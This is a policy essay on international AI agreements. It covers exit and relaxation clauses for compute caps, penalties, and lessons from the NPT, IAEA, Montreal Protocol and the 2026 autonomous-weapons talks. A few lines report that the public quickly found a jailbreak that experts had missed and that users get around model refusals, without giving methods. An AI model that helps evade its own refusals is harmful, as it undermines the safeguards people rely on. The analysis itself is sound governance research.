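An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states when its purpose has been fulfilled. Most explain only how a state may leave. This omission would matter more in an AI treaty, because a compute cap also holds back useful products and most of its supporters intend to raise it once it is safe to do so.

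| When the parties would relax the limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| On a fixed date, unless they vote to extend it | The date has no connection to the danger, and developers can prepare to sprint |
| When a council of experts judges the risk low enough | Governments may weigh the dangers differently from the experts |
| When AI systems pass agreed safety tests | A test may be easier than real use |
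| After a period without serious AI accidents | Weaker AI may be safe when stronger AI is not, and someone could stage an accident to keep the limit |
| When a single monitored global project exists | It needs unusual cooperation, and a state whose membership is essential could block it |
| When they meet conditions that a new body writes later | They may not agree on the conditions |
| Only when every party consents | The limit may outlast the danger |

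The conditions that most closely match the danger are hard to write. In one safety test that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that drew harmful output from an AI system in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

Finke recommends putting the limits in force for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to approve those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. This allows time for research, but if disagreement leads to expiry, a reluctant government can end the limits by refusing to agree. Making the two-year extension automatic would remove the incentive to refuse, though fewer governments might then sign.

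Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He is thinking of an outsider that was far behind but buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members would want to be free of the limit before the outsider could use the data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one of a gigawatt will take 12, so he bases the notice period on the shorter time.

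Four months' notice of withdrawal is short, though not unusually so. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington naval treaty, and the United States gave six months' notice for the ABM and INF treaties. New START and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea says it left in 2003, both require three months.

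Finke treats the members as allies against an outsider. Two rivals inside the agreement would also need a notice period to warn them about each other, and a longer period would give more warning. An exit clause could partly meet both needs by letting a state leave quickly but requiring it to keep inspectors in its data centres until the last day. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. But a great power determined to leave would probably do so anyway, and a clause would at least give the others some warning.

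### Penalties for a great power

The easiest penalty to impose on the United States or China is to stop complying in return. A state can do this without anyone's permission, as the United States did against Russia in 2019 and 2023. The penalty works only if the violator wants its rival to stay bound by the treaty. A country losing the AI race would want this, but one that expected to win might not.

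Withholding something else worked better at Krasnoyarsk. In an AI agreement, this could be access to chips or markets, delivered in instalments so that some of it is always still to come. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not protect Iran, and Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in 2025. Washington and Beijing could similarly let tariff cuts or chip licences lapse unless each certified that the other was complying. Either might then refuse to certify over an unrelated quarrel.

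Broad economic sanctions are less promising, because both countries can retaliate. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Reputation is an even weaker deterrent if the ABM Treaty is a guide, since Russia signed another agreement with the United States within months of the American notice of withdrawal. Finke still expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI agreement, unless they can switch off each other's chips. He adds that a good reputation is most valuable while countries with advanced AI still need to trade with countries without it, which may not last.

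If the only response to a violation is to end the agreement, governments will tend to overlook small violations. An unexplained gap in a data centre's compute accounts could instead lead to extra inspections, then to a halt in chip deliveries, and only later to withdrawal. These steps would need deadlines, which the INF Treaty's commission did not have. If the parties had only seven months to respond, they could not spend a year arguing about what a cluster had been doing. They could agree in advance that a suspect site shuts down until inspectors are satisfied, and that the accuser pays for the lost time if the suspicion proves wrong.

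## Bringing in other states

An AI deal between the United States and China could fail if a country outside it caught up. Suppose the two countries stop improving their AI for five years, and a third is two years behind them. Even if the third country learns nothing from them, it catches up after two years and has three more to pull ahead. The United States and China would expect this, and each would want to leave the agreement before it happened.

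An AI developer could cause the same problem by moving its staff and model weights to a country outside the treaty and renting chips there. Similarly, shipowners have long registered vessels in Panama and Liberia, partly to escape stricter rules at home.

Finke expects the members of an AI agreement to press other states to join, since the dangers would reach everyone. He thinks every state that could host frontier development would probably end up signing. But the states being pressed to join might resent the terms, because a limit on training would stop them from catching up while the leaders kept the models they had already built.

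*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five members as nuclear-weapon states and bars the others from acquiring nuclear weapons.

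### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They qualify because they tested a bomb before 1967, and the treaty gives them different duties from its other members.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep theirs, but may not help others to get them | May not make or acquire any |
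| Inspections | None required | Must accept checks on all their nuclear material |
| Civilian technology | Promise to share it | Have a right to use it |
| Disarmament | Promise to negotiate in good faith | Make the same promise |

The weaker states have precise duties that inspectors can check, but the promise to negotiate on disarmament has no dates or numbers. Indian officials have called the result "nuclear apartheid".

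Most governments joined anyway because they had little prospect of building a bomb and did not want their neighbours to have one. Several that could have built one relied on American protection. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, though scholars disagree about how much the treaty has helped keep the number so low.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They see no similar basis for a broad AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. This suggests that the United States and China would have to agree on terms between themselves before they could recruit other states.

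### What the inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under its system of checks, called safeguards, governments report how much uranium and plutonium they have, and inspectors check these reports using their own measurements, seals and cameras. They treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

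Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq exploited this by working on enrichment in secret, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives much more information and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. An AI inspectorate would need the power from the start to look for undeclared data centres, because governments may not agree to add it later.

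### Suppliers and holdouts

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear equipment then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for selling it. In 1992 its members decided that, except for the five nuclear-weapon states, they would sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

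This gave outsiders a reason to join until 2008, when the group exempted India at the urging of the United States. India regained access to the trade while keeping its nuclear weapons, so other states had less reason to believe they would lose anything by staying out.

Pakistan got around the suppliers by stealing from them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

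### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal the next year, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

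North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea still carried out a nuclear test in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister puts the total at 80 to 120.

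A state can therefore gain technology as a treaty member and use it freely after leaving. An AI agreement could require a departing state to return or disable the chips it received as a member, though this would work only if other states could switch the chips off remotely.

### Iran

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but inspectors have lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. A 2015 agreement with six major powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, enough for reactor fuel. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons.

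On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon did too. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear sites.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the 2025 attacks. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is left. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but not the bombed sites, so the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

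The formal response has been slow. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the IAEA board three times put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. The board did so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and both can veto any action by the Council.

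Iran's position has hardened. In June 2026, after reaching an interim deal, Iran and the United States were already arguing over when inspections would begin. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under that deal, while Iran insisted on a final deal first, according to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* (2026). On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the request was meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. An inspection would reveal this whatever his motives, which makes this a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off.

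Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has also said that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it can demand inspections, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iranian lawmakers have registered bills to leave the NPT but are waiting for the country's leaders to decide, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

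Supporters of the strikes can point to Iran's record of concealment and to enrichment far beyond the needs of its power plant. But other governments will notice that Iran was attacked while it was still in the treaty, at sites open to inspection, whereas North Korea left it and built bombs. A state asked to declare its AI data centres might worry that its rivals would use the declaration as a list of targets.

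### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. In May 2026 they failed to adopt one for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important obstacle was the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities was no longer in the text.

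By the last draft, negotiators had also removed language expressing concern about North Korea's programme and directly calling on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that such meetings should not focus on these issues. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blames the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Both explanations can be true. A regional dispute stopped each text, but more progress on disarmament would have given other members more reason to defend the treaty. The failure did not cancel any state's obligations, but half a century after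 the treaty took effect, the weaker states are still waiting for much of what they were promised.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances began with a modest limit that members later tightened. The 1987 text required richer members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

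They could move this fast because the protocol treats a tighter schedule as an "adjustment". If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt one, provided it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The adjustment then binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the adjustment rule to lower a compute cap, but neither the United States nor China would readily let other states outvote it.

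The protocol also made it expensive to stay out. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped selling CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators containing CFCs from them. Such bans put more pressure on outsiders as more states join. Suppose that avoiding the rules saves a country 3 units a year, while losing access to the whole world market would cost it 10. If members make up 20% of the market, staying out costs the country 2, which is less than it saves. Once they make up 40%, staying out costs 4, and the country does better to join. Its entry then raises the cost for the remaining outsiders.

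Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave developing members that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still held back until members created a fund in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with a further $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

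Substitutes for CFCs made all this affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed controls but came to support an international limit in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a global rule would keep foreign competitors from undercutting it. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain from a phase-out even if it acted alone, because fewer of its people would get skin cancer. In terms of the earlier AI example, the United States preferred to pause whatever its rival did.

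Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

In 2018, scientists discovered one serious violation: emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. AI also lacks a good substitute. A frontier developer might earn money from safer or more specialised models, but nobody yet knows how to provide everything customers want from powerful AI without the danger.

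### Access to chips

Offering access to chips is the most promising way to draw other states into an AI agreement, because the chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI processors. The United States already uses this concentration in its export controls. Under a treaty, the suppliers would instead sell to any state that accepted its limits and inspections.

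Every important supplier would have to take part, including China, whose own chip industry could otherwise supply states that stay out. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult because Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after Beijing took China's seat at the UN in 1971, but inspectors still visit its nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States.

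Withholding supply also works more slowly with chips than with nuclear fuel. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a data centre can keep using the chips it has. Its owner would fall behind only gradually, as others bought newer chips.

### Paying states to join

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, would have its members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly limit the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. Its model is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint long made about the nuclear regime.

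The form of payment matters because a generous gift of chips would also give the recipient the means to break the treaty. The chips for the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost about $300 million, not much more than the Montreal fund's first budget, and the cluster could finish a large training run in about a month.

The main objection to copying the nuclear bargain is that AI's benefits and dangers often come from the same ability. A model good enough at virology to design a vaccine may also help someone design a weapon. Nuclear power is easier to separate from weapons. A country can get electricity from a reactor without making its own fuel, as the United Arab Emirates does, and reactor fuel is no use in a bomb without further enrichment. The separation is only partial, because the plants that make the fuel can also make weapons material, but inspectors can monitor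 those plants.

Remote access would separate them somewhat better. A poorer state could receive free use of a powerful model, or computing time for its hospitals and universities, while the weights stayed in a guarded data centre abroad. The provider could refuse dangerous requests and cut off a state that left the treaty. However, users sometimes get around refusals, and they can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The recipient would also depend on a foreign company that could read its queries or withdraw the service during an unrelated quarrel. The offer would be more attractive if several providers competed and an international body decided when to suspend access.

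Help with safety could also be offered to states as an incentive to join, but it may expose secrets. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He found that the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could reveal sensitive information.

### Security guarantees

Some states gave up nuclear weapons programmes because an ally promised to defend them. In the 1970s the United States threatened its alliance with South Korea to press it to abandon a secret programme, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. American troops in the country made the promise of protection easier to believe. Ukraine received much weaker assurances in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders,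 but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

For AI, a guarantee might mean defending members against cyber-attacks or sharing defensive models with them before a wider release. This would suit allies that already trust Washington or Beijing. It would do less for a non-aligned state, and nothing for one that fears its guarantor. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, there would also be a commitment problem, since nobody could punish the owner for ignoring the guarantee.

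### Certifying countries

Access to markets has worked well in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits the national regulators that apply them. Its members can ground an airline, though the agency itself cannot. The United States, for example, bars a country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports if it judges that the country's regulator falls short of those standards.

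Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for civilian AI in 2023. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether their regulators enforce agreed standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to export AI chips to them. Few governments could ignore a joint refusal by the United States, China and the European Union, which together account for about 60% of world economic output. A company that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in those markets and its supply of chips.

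However, customs officers could not easily tell which goods had been made with AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and dropped the idea as impractical. Restrictions on chips, cloud computing and AI services would be easier to enforce.

Certification also depends on honest national regulators. Governments generally want their aircraft to be safe, but a government secretly training a banned model would want its regulator to ignore the violation. The scheme therefore seems better suited to stopping companies from seeking out countries with lax rules than to restraining a great power.

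### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether they met safety standards.

Founding such an agency would be only a first step, as the IAEA's history shows. The IAEA existed for 13 years before the NPT required most members to open all their nuclear material to its inspectors. Even now, the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian sites it may inspect, and it cannot inspect their arsenals. That exemption was tolerable in a treaty meant to stop weapons from spreading to new states. In AI, the most dangerous projects are likely to be in the leading states, so an agency with the same exemption would miss them.

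## Multilateral talks on AI and the consensus rule

Before an agency can inspect AI projects, governments have to agree on the text that creates the agency. Many disarmament talks make decisions by consensus, so a single government's objection can block an agreement. For more than a decade, this rule has hindered talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike.

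The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but all 128 parties to the convention have a say in whether to adopt it.

### Twelve years of drafting

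A News reports that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The laws of war already require armies to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of a new treaty doubt that a machine can make these judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restrictions on the rest. Opponents say existing law is enough.

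Government experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the CCW's members then set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). At the 2021 review conference, most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings.

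In 2023 members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). This wording let both Austria, which hoped the result would become a treaty, and Russia, which hoped it would not, take part in the work. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

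The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it and call for human judgement and control. They also cover responsibility and ways to reduce risk. The ICRC had judged that a late draft was a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations.

Reaching consensus required concessions. In an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. According to the Ukrainian agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

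### How one objection shapes a text

Under a consensus rule, the chair puts forward a proposal and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the proposal passes without a vote. A government that dislikes a text can still choose not to object, so consensus is slightly easier to reach than unanimous support.

Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and try to remove the brackets one pair at a time. Even settled paragraphs remain provisional. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records that the experts worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can therefore give way on one paragraph in return for a concession on another. It can also win concessions throughout the draft and still threaten to reject the whole.

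If the talks fail, the existing law stays in place, so the state most content with that law loses least from failure and can hold out longest. The other states have to choose between a weaker text and none. In talks on autonomous weapons, this gives the advantage to the countries building them.

Members can also object on procedural grounds, because they must agree on the agenda and on who may attend. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the members met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reports that the following year's meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

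Supporters of a strong ban can also use the consensus rule to block a weaker one. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have prohibited older cluster munitions and allowed many newer ones. The protocol failed after about 50 states objected, most of them because they had already accepted a complete ban under another treaty and did not want a weaker standard beside it.

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the states that have the weapons in the talks. Russia's delegate called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject, and Britain's called it uniquely suited. Rules that Russia and the United States had accepted would affect far more weapons than rules written without them. But under consensus, a state that objects to a protocol stops others from adopting it among themselves, even though it could decline to join. A state may have reason to object even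 to a ban it would not join, because the ban can embarrass governments that ignore it, close export markets and make it harder for them to fight alongside allies that have joined.

### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to five that states should negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

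The vote did not bind the CCW, whose members met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly review. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). That was well short of the 163 that had voted for negotiations in New York, many of which had apparently not committed themselves to a treaty.

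Russia opposed new restrictions. Its delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing argument for restrictions. He had also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States also resisted a binding treaty. It proposed a five-year timetable, while France wanted a mix of binding and voluntary provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. American delegates pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week.

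Other states' positions are harder to establish. The Guardian's report, which Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* summarises in Romanian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the opponents of a binding law. But it describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting or being open to a new protocol. Some of these governments may have been willing to accept a protocol they did not want.

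On the first morning, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. This blocked the agenda and forced most of the week's discussion to be held in private. When the talks overran on Friday, the delegates moved to a smaller room because the main hall was needed for the opening of the world chess championship. During one break they crowded around the Russian representative, AFP reported in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

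A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said nobody was innocent and suggested other countries were behind Russia. His suggestion is difficult to check under a consensus rule, because once one state has objected, any others that oppose negotiations don't need to object themselves.

A draft that AFP saw on Friday would have launched negotiations towards a protocol, mainly to write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Before dawn on 21 November, members settled on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes that wording from the Guardian.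 The experts have two years, and in 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

| Year of mandate | What the experts had to do | Time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | 10 days in 2022 | Left open |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | 30 days in 2024–2026 | Left open |
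| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | 2027 and 2028 | Left open, with a recommendation due in 2028 |

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president had called in 2023 for such a treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

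According to A News, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find another way to act on the vote of the 163. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The mandate goes slightly further than the earlier ones, since the experts must now draft an instrument and not only list what it might contain. But they will again need consensus in 2028, so any state that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse it again. By then, more armies will have built their plans around these weapons.

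### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have bypassed the CCW before. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada invited every willing state to return within 14 months and sign a ban. CCW members have not restricted another weapon since May 1996, although a 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

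The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and for some mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

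Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. It started talks in February 2007, after another deadlock in the CCW, and more than 100 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had this timeline in mind when she said in Geneva that states could agree on a treaty in 15 months and did not need the five years that the United States proposed.

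Both treaties accomplished a good deal without the United States, Russia or China. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though new wars later pushed them up again. Part of the fall came from clearance work, which donors might have funded without the treaties.

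The bans may also have influenced countries that did not join them. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, but it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the landmine treaty existed, and its restraint depended on having little need for them. In 2023 it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty.

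Russia has used cluster munitions and landmines extensively in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours have since left the treaties banning them. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it. Norway also borders Russia but has not left.

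Withdrawing from the landmine treaty takes six months, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave while it was at war. Despite this rule, it said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for.

Enough states support a treaty on autonomous weapons that they could probably agree on a text outside the CCW just as quickly. The treaty would be harder to sustain, because armies increasingly rely on drones and radio jamming gives them a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself. Members would also find it harder to check one another, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, whereas a destroyed mine can't be used again. Such a treaty might still stop companies in member states from selling the weapons and discourage their spread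 to armed groups, but it would do little to restrain Russia, Israel or the United States.

### Why blinding lasers were different

The CCW's members agreed by consensus in October 1995 to ban blinding lasers, before any army had used them widely. By then the United States and China had both developed lasers that could blind people. The American government had opposed a ban but changed its policy shortly before the final negotiations and cancelled one of its systems.

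The protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy. Accidental blinding from a legitimate use does not violate it. Governments kept the lasers they relied on and gave up a weapon that had limited value, horrified the public and could have blinded their own soldiers.

Negotiators could look for something similar in AI. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, for example, might exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which already work too fast for a person to approve each shot. But Russia and the United States would not accept even a commitment to negotiate binding rules in 2026. Autonomy also helps with many more military tasks than blinding does, so an exemption broad enough to satisfy the main armies might leave little to ban.

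### Taking a treaty to the General Assembly

States can also get round a veto through the UN General Assembly. It cannot impose a treaty, but a majority can open negotiations or adopt a finished text for states to sign. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three.

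After India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1996, its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty can enter into force only once 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including India, have ratified it. Several never have, so 30 years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it required every leading AI power to ratify. Without that requirement, it could take effect among countries that have no frontier developers to restrain.

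Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as a possible forum if the CCW cannot agree. Its 163 votes would be more than enough to begin talks there. The two years of CCW talks may delay that step, because governments unsure about a treaty can now say they are waiting for 2028.

### Other multilateral work on AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only treaty devoted to AI that is open to countries around the world. Only the EU had ratified it by September 2026. Its drafters won wide support partly by leaving out the hardest subjects. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks they pose by other means.

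The UN has concentrated on building shared knowledge about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses research in yearly reports but does not recommend policies. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither body can set limits or inspect anyone. However, the panel could give governments a common account of the danger, which negotiators would need before agreeing on limits.

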